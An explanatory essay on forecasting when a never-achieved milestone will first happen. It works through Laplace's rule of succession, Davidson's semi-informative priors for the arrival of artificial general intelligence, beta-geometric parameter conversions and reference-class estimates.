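# Forecasting when a milestone will be reached, and how the forecast changes when the milestone or the trial is redefined

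## Forecasting a first success from a record of failures

Some forecasts concern things that have never happened, such as the first working version of a new technology or the first proof of a famous conjecture. Often the only hard record is a run of years in which people tried and failed. Mathematicians have had ways of turning such a record into a probability since the eighteenth century, and forecasters of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently taken them up again.

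The share of past attempts that succeeded is useless for estimating the chance of a first success, because it is zero whether there were three attempts or three thousand. A forecaster who relied on it would have to call the event impossible after a single failure.

### Trials, start dates and two kinds of chance

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a convenient example because the record of failed attempts to prove it is now complete. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

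Anyone forecasting that proof first had to define the milestone, the trial and the start date. The milestone is the event whose first occurrence is being forecast, as specified in a written definition. Here it is a correct proof. A trial is one unit of opportunity for success, and a year of work by mathematicians is a natural choice. The start date is the date from which failures count as evidence. Nobody could have proved the hypothesis before Riemann stated it, so the absence of a proof in 1800 is not evidence of how hard it was to prove.

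On New Year's Day 2026, after 166 years without a proof, a forecaster could ask how likely a proof was that year. This is a conditional chance, the probability that the next trial succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. (Statisticians also call it the hazard.) A forecaster in 1859 could have asked how likely it was that the first proof would come in 2026. This is an unconditional chance, judged at the outset, and it is smaller because 166 years of failure have to come first. It equals the probability that all the earlier trials fail multiplied by the conditional chance for 2026.

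The conditional and unconditional chances can differ greatly. Under the classical rule for such problems, the conditional chance of a proof in 2026 was 1 in 168, while the unconditional chance, as of 1859, was about 1 in 28,000. A statement such as "there is a 1% chance that it happens in 2050" could mean either, so a forecaster has to say which.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The classical rule, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assumes that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, p, and that the outcome of one trial does not affect another. It also assumes that, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

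The rule can be derived without calculus. We can treat p as a point chosen at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial is another point chosen at random on the same line, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of p, which happens with probability p.

- The first n trials all fail if p lies to the left of all n trial points. That makes n + 1 points in total, each equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of n straight failures is 1/(n + 1).
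- By the same argument, the chance of n + 1 straight failures is 1/(n + 2).
- The chance that the first n trials fail and the next one succeeds is the difference between the two: 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2), or 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)]. This is the unconditional chance that trial n + 1 brings the first success.
- Dividing it by the chance of n straight failures, 1/(n + 1), leaves 1/(n + 2). This is the conditional chance for the next trial, and it is Laplace's rule for a record that consists only of failures.

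If the record does contain successes, with r successes in m trials, the rule becomes (r + 1)/(m + 2). This is the share of successes after adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record. These additions are called virtual successes and virtual failures, and they keep the estimate above zero.

In this model p is constant, but the forecaster's estimate of p falls with each failure because a long run of failures would be unlikely if p were large. The estimate is 1/10 after 8 failures and 1/100 after 98.

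Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again the next day at 1,826,214 to one. Zabell (1989) notes in *The Rule of Succession* that this calculation brought Laplace perhaps more ridicule than anything else he wrote. Those who mocked it tended to leave out his next sentence, which said that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Richard Price, who had published Thomas Bayes's work on the same problem half a century earlier, similarly warned that such deductions "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". Both men meant the calculation for someone who knows only the count of past outcomes.

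The rule's weak point is its assumption that all values of p are equally likely, a reliance on indifference that Zabell calls its Achilles heel. This assumption commits the forecaster to a probability of exactly 1/2 for the first trial, whatever the event. John Maynard Keynes followed the underlying idea through and asked, in earnest, whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic. The formula does not depend on the endless series of trials in the usual derivation, which worried some philosophers. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived the same formula for balls drawn from an urn of limited size.

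### The rule applied to human-level AI

The same weakness appears when Laplace's rule is applied to AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report published in March 2021 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson began with the rule to show why it needed replacing.

The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as a computer program, or a collection of programs, that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money than a human would cost. A single system could qualify, and so could many narrower systems that together can perform those tasks. A machine that matched a human scientist but cost a thousand times the scientist's salary would not qualify.

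Davidson took 1956 as the start date because it was the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most accounts treat as the founding of AI as a field and which already aimed at something like AGI. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 64 failures by 2020. Under the rule, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/66, or about 1.5%.

The chance of success by 2036 is one minus the chance that all 16 further years end in failure. The chance of failure is 65/66 in the first of those years, 66/67 in the second, and so on down to 80/81. Multiplying these fractions cancels each denominator against the next numerator and leaves 65/81, or 0.80, so the chance of AGI by 2036 comes out at 20%. The same calculation gives even odds after 65 further years, in 2085. This is the source of the common rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some number of years will probably last about as long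 again.

The rule has to work for every length of record, and it goes badly wrong when there is no record at all, even though 20% may not look absurd. Anyone applying it in 1956, before the first year of work, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within that year. They would have put the chance of ten straight failures at 1/11, and so the chance of success within the first decade at 91%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's method by a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that, by this rule, the people at the Dartmouth conference should have believed these figures.

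No knowledge of computers is needed to reject them. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956.

Davidson argues that 64 years of failure have not removed the excess optimism that Laplace's rule starts with. A forecaster who uses the rule doubts that AGI will arrive next year only because it has not arrived so far, and leaves out another good reason for doubt, which is that the project looked hard before anyone began. Leaving out that reason inflates the forecast in 2020 as well as in 1956. If the chance for the first year is set at 1/300 instead of 1/2, and everything else stays the same, the probability of AGI by 2036 drops from 20% to about 4%.

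Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. By the rule of thumb, it should stand for about another month, which is silly because most buildings last far longer. The reasoning becomes acceptable only when something has lasted much longer than anyone first expected, because by then the record outweighs whatever people believed at the start.

Expressing ignorance in a different way does not help either. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative to Laplace's equal weighting, puts more weight on values of p close to 0 and close to 1. It still gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and an 82% chance within the first ten years. Laplace's rule also gives different answers for the early years when the forecaster counts in months instead of years, but this defect too results from the fixed 50% for the first trial.

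The assumption that p is constant can also be challenged. Technology builds on itself, so AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson accepts this and tests how much it matters with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. When both models are set to give the same chance of success within the first hundred years, the sequential model starts with a much lower annual chance. After about fifty years, the annual chances in the two models are within a factor of two of each other. A forecaster who knows only that the work is unfinished cannot rule out that a single step remains. Davidson acknowledges that the comparison covers only a few kinds of model and does not settle the matter.

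### Davidson's question and what the answer leaves out

Davidson's correction keeps the arithmetic of trials and failures but replaces the fixed 50% with a considered judgement. Suppose someone went into isolation in 1956 and received one message a year, stating how much research effort and computing power had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet been built. The question is roughly what probability that person should assign in 2021 to AGI being built by a given date.

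Such a person still has common sense and knows roughly how long ambitious technologies take. The resulting forecast is therefore "semi-informative", meaning that it assumes some knowledge, unlike Laplace's rule, but much less than a working AI researcher has. Four inputs determine the forecast.

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds, judged before any failure.
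- The number of virtual successes sets how quickly the estimate falls as failures mount up, with fewer meaning a faster fall.
- The start date fixes which failures count.
- The trial definition fixes what one trial is, for instance a calendar year or a 1% increase in computing power.

Laplace's rule is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success. Of the four inputs, the first-trial probability affects the answer most and is the hardest to determine.

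The method is meant for cases of deep uncertainty and is a poor choice for many other forecasts. If a company has announced the release date of its next phone, a forecaster should use that date. If an election must take place by a legal deadline, a model that always leaves some chance of a very long wait is unsuitable. Where progress can be measured directly, as with the number of transistors on a chip, extending the trend will usually work better than counting failures.

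Davidson's central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18% under other assumptions that seemed defensible. Davidson chose 2036 to compare the result with a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. The 8% is an average over several versions of the model, which Davidson weighted by intuition. It represents a reasonable degree of belief for someone with very limited evidence, and Davidson offered it as a starting point to be adjusted up or down using the evidence that person lacked.

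The estimate left out a great deal of evidence that was available even in 2021, including what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving, how much of the distance to AGI researchers had covered, and when the researchers themselves expected to get there. Some of this evidence would have lowered the estimate. Davidson thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high, given how far the systems of the day were from AGI, and calculated that ruling out success before 2025 would cut the 8% to 4.6%. Other evidence would have raised the estimate, including surveys of experts, who gave higher probabilities for the coming decades.

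The 8% is not a forecast for today, and the publisher warns in a note on the report that some of the content may be outdated. Most of the evidence added since 2021 is of the kind that the model excludes by design. Someone still in isolation at the end of 2026 would know that research effort and computing power had kept growing, but would not have heard that an AI system had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

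## Converting a probability over a fixed period into model parameters

Davidson's forecast depends more on the first-trial probability, here the chance that the first year of work succeeds, than on any other number. Few people can judge whether that chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 300 for a hard problem, but many could say whether 25% is a sensible probability of success within 100 years. The 25% figure is a fixed-period probability, the probability that the first success comes within a stated period. Simple arithmetic converts it into a first-trial probability, so a forecaster can estimate whichever is easier to judge.

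### The beta-geometric model

Like Laplace's rule, the beta-geometric model assumes a constant but unknown chance p, but it does not require all values of p to be equally likely. It describes the forecaster's uncertainty about p with a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). When α and β are both 1, the curve is flat, which is Laplace's assumption. When α is 1 and β is 300, the probability that p is below 1 in 100 is about 95%.

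The two numbers are the virtual successes (α) and the virtual failures (β). As in Laplace's rule, the estimated probability of success on the next trial is the share of successes among all results, virtual and real. Before the first trial, this share is α/(α + β), the first-trial probability. After n failures, it is α/(α + β + n).

If p were known, the chance that the first success came on trial t would be p(1 − p)^(t − 1), because t − 1 failures have to come first. This is the geometric distribution. Averaging it over a beta distribution for p gives the beta-geometric distribution. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *“How to Project Customer Retention” Revisited*, trace it to Pielou, who derived it in 1962 to describe runs of species in plant populations. Two years later Potter and Parker used it for the number of menstrual cycles before a woman conceives. Fertility researchers still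 combine the geometric and beta distributions in this way, as in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*.

Fertility also illustrates why the estimate falls. In one worked example in *Time to Pregnancy*, a couple's chance of conceiving in the next cycle is 36.4% before they start trying and 30.3% after one unsuccessful cycle. The couple has not changed, but couples who conceive easily tend to do so right away, so those still trying after a month are less fertile on average.

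The same sorting happens among subscribers to a service. In *How to Project Customer Retention*, Fader and Hardie (2007) assumed that each customer has a fixed yearly probability of cancelling and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution across customers. The share of remaining customers who cancel then falls each year, although no customer has become more loyal. Fader and Hardie fitted the model to seven years of data on two groups of customers and predicted how many would be left after twelve years. The predictions were too high by 4% and 2%. For the group with the 4% error, a straight line fitted to the same data was 81% too low and a quadratic curve was 92% too high.

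A single milestone has only one p, so the beta distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about p rather than how p varies across a real population. The algebra is the same, but the accuracy of the customer forecasts is not evidence that a beta distribution is right for a milestone that nobody has reached.

### From a stated probability to a first-trial probability

The formulas are very simple when there is one virtual success (α = 1). In the earlier picture, p was a single random point on a line, and a trial succeeded if it landed to the left of p. Now p is the leftmost of β random points, and the rule for success is the same. The more points there are, the closer p is likely to be to zero.

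The first n trials all fail if the leftmost of all β + n points is one of the original β. Every point is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of n straight failures is β/(β + n). (The formula also holds when β is not a whole number.) This leaves

P(success within n trials) = n/(β + n).

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are therefore n/β. Doubling the period doubles the odds, and the chance of success reaches 50% after β trials.

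Solving for β gives the conversion. If the forecaster states a probability q for a period of n trials, then

β = n(1 − q)/q,

and the first-trial probability is 1/(β + 1). Take 25% in 20 years, a figure Davidson made up to illustrate the method. Here β is 20 × 0.75/0.25, or 60, and the first-trial probability is 1/61. A probability of 25% in 100 years gives β = 300 and a first-trial probability of 1/301, close to Davidson's central value of 1/300. A probability of 50% in 50 years gives β = 50 and 1/51.

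It is tempting to skip the model and ask what constant annual chance would add up to 25% over 20 years. The answer is 1.43%, because 0.9857 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.75. The model starts higher, at 1/61 or 1.64%. It has to, because its annual chance falls with every failure and the total must still come to 25%. The annual chance reaches 1.43% in the tenth year and 1.25% in the twentieth. (The last figure is also what we get by simply dividing 25% by 20. With one virtual success, that division always gives the chance for the final trial of the period.)

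Beyond the first 20 years, the two calculations give different results. If those years pass without success, a known constant chance gives another 25% for the next 20, while the model gives 20%. Over a century, the constant chance adds up to 76% and the model to 63%. They differ because the model's estimate of the annual chance falls with each failure, whereas someone certain of the annual chance has no reason to revise it, however many failures occur. Davidson rejects the constant chance because, although 1 in 300 per year may be a reasonable starting point, nobody should still hold that estimate after 10,000 years of failed effort.

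### Adding the observed failures

Real failures simply join the virtual ones. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m/(β + n + m).

With β = 299, 64 failures from 1956 to 2020, and 16 more years to 2036, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The table applies the formula to the three stated probabilities.

| Stated probability | β | First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in the next 16 years after 64 failures |
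|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in 50 years | 50 | 1/51 | 24% | 12% |
| 25% in 20 years | 60 | 1/61 | 21% | 11% |
| 25% in 100 years | 300 | 1/301 | 5.1% | 4.2% |

The 64 failures roughly halve the two optimistic forecasts but barely change the pessimistic one, because someone who expected success to take centuries learns little from six decades without it. Davidson concludes that "people have tried for ages and failed" is a weak argument for a very low forecast. In this model, a very low forecast has to come mainly from believing before the work began that the problem was extremely hard.

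The forecaster doesn't need to track which failures were real and which were virtual. Someone who started at 1/10 and has seen 10 failures makes the same forecasts as someone who started at 1/20 and has seen none. Both give 1/20 for the next trial, and both will give 1/30 after ten more failures.

The difference between the chance of success in one trial and the chance over a period needs care. Epoch AI's explanation of the method gives Davidson's preferred first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is the resulting forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would imply β = 24 and even odds of success by 1980.

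### What a single probability leaves open

All of this assumes one virtual success. One stated probability cannot determine both α and β, and different values of α give different forecasts from the same starting point.

The effect of α is easiest to see if we write γ for the inverse of the first-trial probability, so that γ is 100 when the first trial has a 1-in-100 chance. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

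1/(γ + n/α).

Each failure counts once when α is 1, twice when α is 0.5, and as a tenth of a failure when α is 10. Davidson suggests choosing α by looking at how much a given run of failures would change the estimate.

| Virtual successes (α) | At the start | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/100 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/100 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/100 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
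| 10 | 1/100 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

If the annual chance were 1 in 100, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing 100 failures in a row. Davidson thinks so mild a surprise doesn't justify cutting the estimate to 1/1,100, but also finds it unreasonable to leave it almost unchanged at 1/110. Davidson relies on these intuitions to arrive at values between 0.5 and 1.

The extreme values of α are sometimes appropriate. A value of α = 10 suits a forecaster who is already confident about how hard the problem is, perhaps because many very similar problems have taken about the same effort. A value of α = 0.1 suits a forecaster who thinks the problem is either quite easy or extremely hard, so a few failures are enough to suggest that it is extremely hard.

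A smaller α also makes very long waits more likely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that success takes more than 10,000 years is 3% when α is 1 and 12% when α is 0.5.

The total number of virtual results, α + β, is a misleading measure for comparing how firm forecasters are. Suppose the total is fixed at 20. A forecaster who starts at 1/2 moves only to 1/3 after ten failures, which seems stubborn given how surprising the failures are. A forecaster who starts at 1/500 moves to 1/750 after ten failures, even though they should be no surprise. If α is fixed at 10 instead, the first forecaster still moves to 1/3, but the second moves only to 1/501.

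### Using a second probability

A forecaster who finds it hard to judge α can state a second fixed-period probability instead. For any α, the chance that n trials all fail is a product of n fractions, β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) and so on, which a spreadsheet can calculate. The forecaster picks a value of α, adjusts β until the model matches the first stated probability, and checks whether it also matches the second. If it does not, the forecaster tries another α.

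All the curves in the next table give 25% in 20 years.

| Virtual successes (α) | Probability within 40 years | Probability within 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 66% |
| 1 | 40% | 77% |
| 10 | 43% | 92% |
| Known constant chance | 44% | 94% |

In the 40-year column, moving from one virtual success to complete certainty about p changes the probability by less than four percentage points, and few people can state a probability that precisely. Asking for a second probability over a much longer period, such as 200 years, separates the curves better, provided that the forecaster has a considered view about that period.

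The number of virtual successes, α, matters less than the update table suggests if the forecaster keeps the stated probability fixed. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%. Halving the virtual successes reduces that chance to 6.4%, but it also reduces the probability of success within the first 100 years from 50% to 43%. A forecaster who meant 50% should restore it by raising the first-trial probability.

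Davidson illustrates the correction by raising the first-trial probability to 1/50, which brings the probability by 2036 back to 8.0%. This overshoots somewhat, since it makes the 100-year probability 56% instead of 50%. Restoring 50% requires a first-trial probability of about 1/68, which gives 7.3% by 2036, so the correction cancels more than a third of the original drop. When the stated probability is 25% in 100 years, the correction cancels about half the drop. The probability by 2036 is 4.2% with one virtual success, falls to 3.6% with half a virtual success, and rises to 3.9% with the correction.

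This is because the years from 2021 to 2036 fall inside the first century of work. The stated probability fixes the total for that century, and changing α can only redistribute probability within it. Forecasts that reach further ahead are not constrained in this way. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, halving the virtual successes cuts the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

### When two stated probabilities do not fit the model

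Some pairs of probabilities for t years and 2t years fit no value of α. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q of success within t years. If the chance of success never changed and the forecaster knew it, the chance of failing for 2t years would be (1 − q)², so the probability of success within 2t years would be 1 − (1 − q)². In this model, the probability for 2t years can lie anywhere between q and that upper limit, depending on α.

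A forecaster might give a 10% chance of success within 25 years and a 30% chance within 50 years. This pair fails the test because the ceiling for 50 years is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The forecaster gives a 90% chance of failure over the first 25 years and a 70% chance of failure over all 50, so if the first 25 years end in failure, the chance of success in the next 25 is 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 22%. The forecaster evidently thinks that success becomes more likely as time passes, even after decades of failure, whereas in the beta-geometric model the chance for the next trial can only fall as failures accumulate.

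Replacing the beta distribution with another distribution over p does not help, because the obstacle is the assumption that p stays constant. Under that assumption, if x is the chance of failing for t years at a given p, the chance of failing for 2t years is x². The average of x² is never smaller than the square of the average of x, so the overall chance of failing for 2t years is at least (1 − q)², whatever the forecaster believes about p.

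Real records sometimes fail the test too. In the group of subscribers that Fader and Hardie call "High End", 13.1% left in the first year and 25.7% had left by the end of the second, above the ceiling of 24.5%. Fader and Hardie treated this as an unexplained blip, but eleven years later Fader and colleagues found that it affected the estimates. Fitting the model to five years of records instead of eight nearly doubled the estimate of α for this group, from 0.67 to 1.28, and more than doubled β. In the other group, which passes the test, both estimates hardly changed.

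A forecaster whose answers fail the test may have made a mistake, so the first step is to point out the 22% and ask whether they meant it. If they did, the right fix depends on why they expect the chance to rise.

- They may think that success was impossible at first. A later start date then solves the problem. If failures count only from about 16 years into the work, with β = 79 and one virtual success, the model gives 10% at 25 years and 30% at 50. Davidson suggests this repair but notes that it is crude, because the chance jumps from zero overnight.
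- They may expect much more work per year in later decades, in which case a unit of effort is a better trial than a year.
- They may think that the milestone needs several achievements, which makes early success very unlikely.
- They may think that each trial really does become more promising with time. Fader and colleagues' beta-discrete-Weibull model allows for this by replacing the number of trials t with a power of it, t^c. With one virtual success, the odds become t^c/β. The pair of 10% and 30% gives c = 1.95, so the odds nearly quadruple each time the period doubles. The annual chance rises until about year 75 and then declines.

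The later start date and the beta-discrete-Weibull model give the same probabilities at 25 and 50 years, the two dates the forecaster was asked about, but different probabilities for any date beyond those. At 100 years, they give 52% and 62% respectively.

### Milestones with a known end-point

The beta-geometric model also fails when the forecaster is confident that the milestone will come before a definite point. In Davidson's example, each trial is a tenfold increase in the number of arithmetic operations used to develop a system. The example assumes that AGI cannot arrive before 10^20 operations and is 90% likely to arrive by 10^40.

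There are 20 trials between the two points, so the conversion formula gives β = 20 × 0.1/0.9, or 2.2. This makes the first-trial probability 31%, and the probability of success reaches 50% after little more than two trials. If the forecaster becomes 95% confident of success by the end-point, the first-trial probability rises to 49%. Because the distribution has a long tail, making success nearly certain by the end puts most of the probability at the beginning, even if the forecaster didn't intend that.

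A log-uniform distribution is the better choice here. It gives each tenfold increase the same unconditional chance of 90%/20, or 4.5%. The conditional chance rises from 4.5% on the first trial to 31% on the twentieth, because the same 4.5% is divided by a shrinking probability that the milestone is still unreached. The beta-geometric model gives exactly the same two figures in reverse, falling from 31% to 4.5%.

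When the trials are years and the end-point is a date, an ordinary uniform distribution can be used instead. Either distribution needs a real end-point. If the forecaster picks the end-point arbitrarily, the chance for each trial is also arbitrary, and it drops to zero once the end-point has passed.

### How much the shape of the curve matters

In 2013, Fallenstein and Mennen modelled the arrival of AGI with a different curve, the Pareto distribution, which is a power law. After n failures, its simplest form gives a chance of m/(n + m) of success in the next m trials, which is the beta-geometric formula without the virtual failures. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 20%, about the same as under Laplace's rule.

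A Pareto forecast depends only on the ratio of future time to time already elapsed, so 30 more years after 30 years of failure have the same chance of success as one more year after one year of failure. Like the rule of thumb about how long things last, this is reasonable only once a project has run far longer than anyone expected. The beta-geometric curve avoids this problem early on and approaches a Pareto curve later, once the real failures far outnumber the virtual ones. With β = 300, 64 failures are far too few for the two curves to be close.

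The forecaster may also think that the milestone could be impossible. The standard way to handle this in fertility research is to assume that some women have no chance of conceiving. *Fecundability and Sterility by Age* compares a model that adds this assumption to a beta distribution of couples' chances with two simpler models: a beta distribution alone, and a single chance for everyone in an age group. Davidson similarly gives AGI a 20% initial probability of being impossible, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 for the remaining 80%. This cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. The 64 failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible only from 20% to 23%.

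Davidson argues that no reasonable change of curve would alter the forecast for 2036 by more than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same view of how hard the problem is (for example, by holding the 100-year probability fixed) and treats the same years as evidence. A curve that expresses deep uncertainty has no sharp peaks or gaps, so two such curves cannot put very different shares of the century's probability into the same 16-year stretch.

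We can check this by forcing a range of curves to give 25% in 100 years.

| Curve | Chance in the next 16 years after 64 failures |
|---|---|
| Beta-geometric, α = 0.1 | 2.0% |
| Beta-geometric, α = 0.5 | 3.9% |
| Beta-geometric, α = 1, with a 20% chance that the milestone is impossible | 4.0% |
| Beta-geometric, α = 1 | 4.2% |
| Known constant chance | 4.5% |
| Equal unconditional chance in every year of the century | 4.8% |
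| Odds that grow with the square of time | 6.3% |
| Odds that grow with the cube of time | 7.1% |

Only the curve with α = 0.1, which Davidson considers unreasonable, differs from 4.2% by more than a factor of two, and it exceeds that factor only slightly. Of the curves that differ in the other direction, those with rising chances come closest to a factor of two.

The argument is still a judgement about which curves are reasonable, and no theorem supports it. A forecaster with a specific reason to expect success between 2021 and 2036 could assign most of the century's 25% probability to those years. Davidson excludes such reasons because they require knowledge that the person in isolation lacks. Moving the start date can also push the probability past the limit. If success was impossible for the first 50 years and the 100-year probability is still 25%, the chance of success in the 16 years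 after 2020 is 8.9%.

Davidson lists eleven other distributions that might give reasonable results but that nobody had checked. At least two are closely related to the beta-geometric model. The Yule–Simon distribution is the case β = 1, and the Lomax distribution gives the same probabilities at whole trials when α = 1. Others, such as the log-normal, are not closely related to it.

The length of the stated period also matters. Davidson's comparisons mostly fix the probability for the first 100 years, and a model in which AGI needs many separate achievements then gives a somewhat higher forecast for 2036 than the simple model. If the forecaster instead fixes a low probability for the first 500 years, the same model can give a lower forecast, because it puts much of the probability after the first century. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in such a pessimistic view but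 gives it some weight.

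## Choosing the fixed-period probability from reference classes

The conversion formula turns a 25% probability of success within 100 years into a first-trial probability of 1/301. The formula works just as well with other probabilities, so the forecaster still has to decide which one is reasonable, usually by looking at how long similar undertakings have taken. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. AGI resembles many kinds of past project, none of them closely, and those projects succeeded at very different rates.

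### Three steps and an invented example

Davidson therefore recommends using several classes together, in three steps.

1. List the classes that seem relevant to how hard the milestone is and how long it might take.
2. For each class, use data and intuition to estimate the first-trial probability or to set a limit on it.
3. Weight the results by how relevant each class is, and combine them with a formal weighted sum or by informal judgement.

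Davidson illustrates the steps with made-up numbers. Suppose researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years. That class puts AGI's first-trial probability near 1/60. Suppose also that fewer than one technology per century automates as much work as AGI would, which puts the chance for any one year below 1/100. Finally, suppose research fields reach ambitious milestones often enough that the chance of success within 50 years should be above 5%, which makes β less than 950 and the first-trial probability greater than roughly 1/1000. A forecaster who sees AGI as a large collection of computer science problems might give the 1/60 little weight and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

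Davidson's real estimate has the same range as the invented figures, so they are easy to mistake for evidence. In the real estimate, a trial is a calendar year of sustained research, so a year in which everyone had given up would not count. The estimate uses a start date of 1956 and one virtual success. Davidson explains in the summary Open Philanthropy published alongside the report that some of the reference classes were meant to point to high probabilities and others to low ones.

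Davidson calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The project was mainly about developing the method, and Davidson chose the four classes because they yielded usable numbers, without claiming they were the most relevant available.

### Ambitious technologies

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is explicitly trying to build. A technology counts as feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades.

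The ideal evidence would be the success rate of all fields with goals of this kind. In a supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson lists successes instead.

| Achievement | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Atom bomb, from before the discovery of the strong nuclear force | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| Understanding how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 |
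| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| From no powered flight to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| Standard model of particle physics, from before the discovery of the electron | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
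| Periodic table, from Lavoisier's textbook on the elements | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| Rapid sequencing and editing of DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 |
| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

If the work on DNA counts as two achievements, the list has eleven, and their median time is 75 years. With one virtual success, that median corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. Davidson treats anything from 1/100 to 1/50 as a naive reading of the list. The upper end, 1/50, corresponds to a 50% chance within 50 years and is the optimistic estimate, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker items.

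One objection is that Davidson picked these cases because they succeeded. The list leaves out projects that failed, and in 1956 nobody could know whether AGI would succeed. Davidson therefore divides the first-trial probability by three, which gives a conservative estimate of 1/300, or 25% in 100 years.

Nine of the eleven achievements took less than a century. For those nine to make up 25% of all comparable projects, there would have to be 36 projects, so the list must be missing 25 that did not succeed within a century. Nobody has counted them, and the true number could easily be half or twice that.

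Davidson gives two reasons to think the bias is no worse than this. First, a year counts as a trial only if a serious field is still working on the problem, and researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects. Second, most experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the successes. Both reasons are somewhat convincing, but the first is weaker for a forecast made in 1956, when nobody knew whether the work would last.

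Other considerations favour the lower figure. AGI may be harder than anything on the list. It may come as thousands of specialised systems, in which case covering every task could take more than a century. Several of the listed achievements were also never targets (physicists in 1895 were not trying to write down the standard model), and research fields may be better at exploring than at hitting targets set in advance.

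The entries for computers, solar panels, electrification and steam also do not match the model, because they measure how long a working device took to spread, whereas the model forecasts a first success. Excluding these four changes the estimate only slightly, to a median of 69 years.

Davidson is more confident about the lower limit. A forecaster can test a first-trial probability by looking at what it implies over longer periods, using the table in the supplement, part of which is shown below.

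| First-trial probability | Within 30 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 38% | 51% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 34% | 50% |
| 1/300 | 9% | 14% | 25% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 1/3000 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/10,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A first-trial probability of 1/10,000 would give a serious field only a 1% chance of reaching one of its central goals in a century. Davidson thinks this is unreasonable, given what other fields have achieved in that time, and proposes that the chance should be more than 3% within 100 years, or more than 1% within 30. Either condition puts the first-trial probability above about 1/3000. Davidson also favours a stricter condition of at least 5% within 50 years, which raises the lower bound to about 1/1000.

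### Technologies that researchers were attempting in 2020

Researchers in 2020 were also trying to build other technologies that might transform the world. If a forecaster gives AGI a substantial probability because a serious field is pursuing it, they should do the same for those technologies, and may then expect an absurd number of breakthroughs. This reference class therefore sets an upper limit on AGI's probability.

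Davidson supposes that there are ten such technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. Davidson therefore puts the first-trial probability below 1/100, or below 1/300 if the expected number is less than 0.25.

The model gives similar figures if we assume that each technology, like AGI, has already gone 64 years without success. If we expect 0.5 successes among ten technologies, each has a 5% chance. For the chance of success in the next ten years to be 5%, β + 64 + 10 must equal 200, so β is 126 and the first-trial probability is 1/127. If we expect 0.25 successes, the first-trial probability is 1/327.

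These limits depend heavily on the number of technologies on the list. If the list has five technologies instead of ten, and the expected number of successes is still 0.5, each technology has a 10% chance and the limit rises to 1/27. Davidson considers the class highly relevant in principle, because a method that gives silly forecasts elsewhere should not be trusted here. But he gives very little weight to the exact numbers.

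One can apply the same test to goals that almost nobody takes seriously, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different. No serious field is looking for the stone, people have failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, and experts do not think the stone is possible. For AGI, the human brain is already an example of a generally intelligent system.

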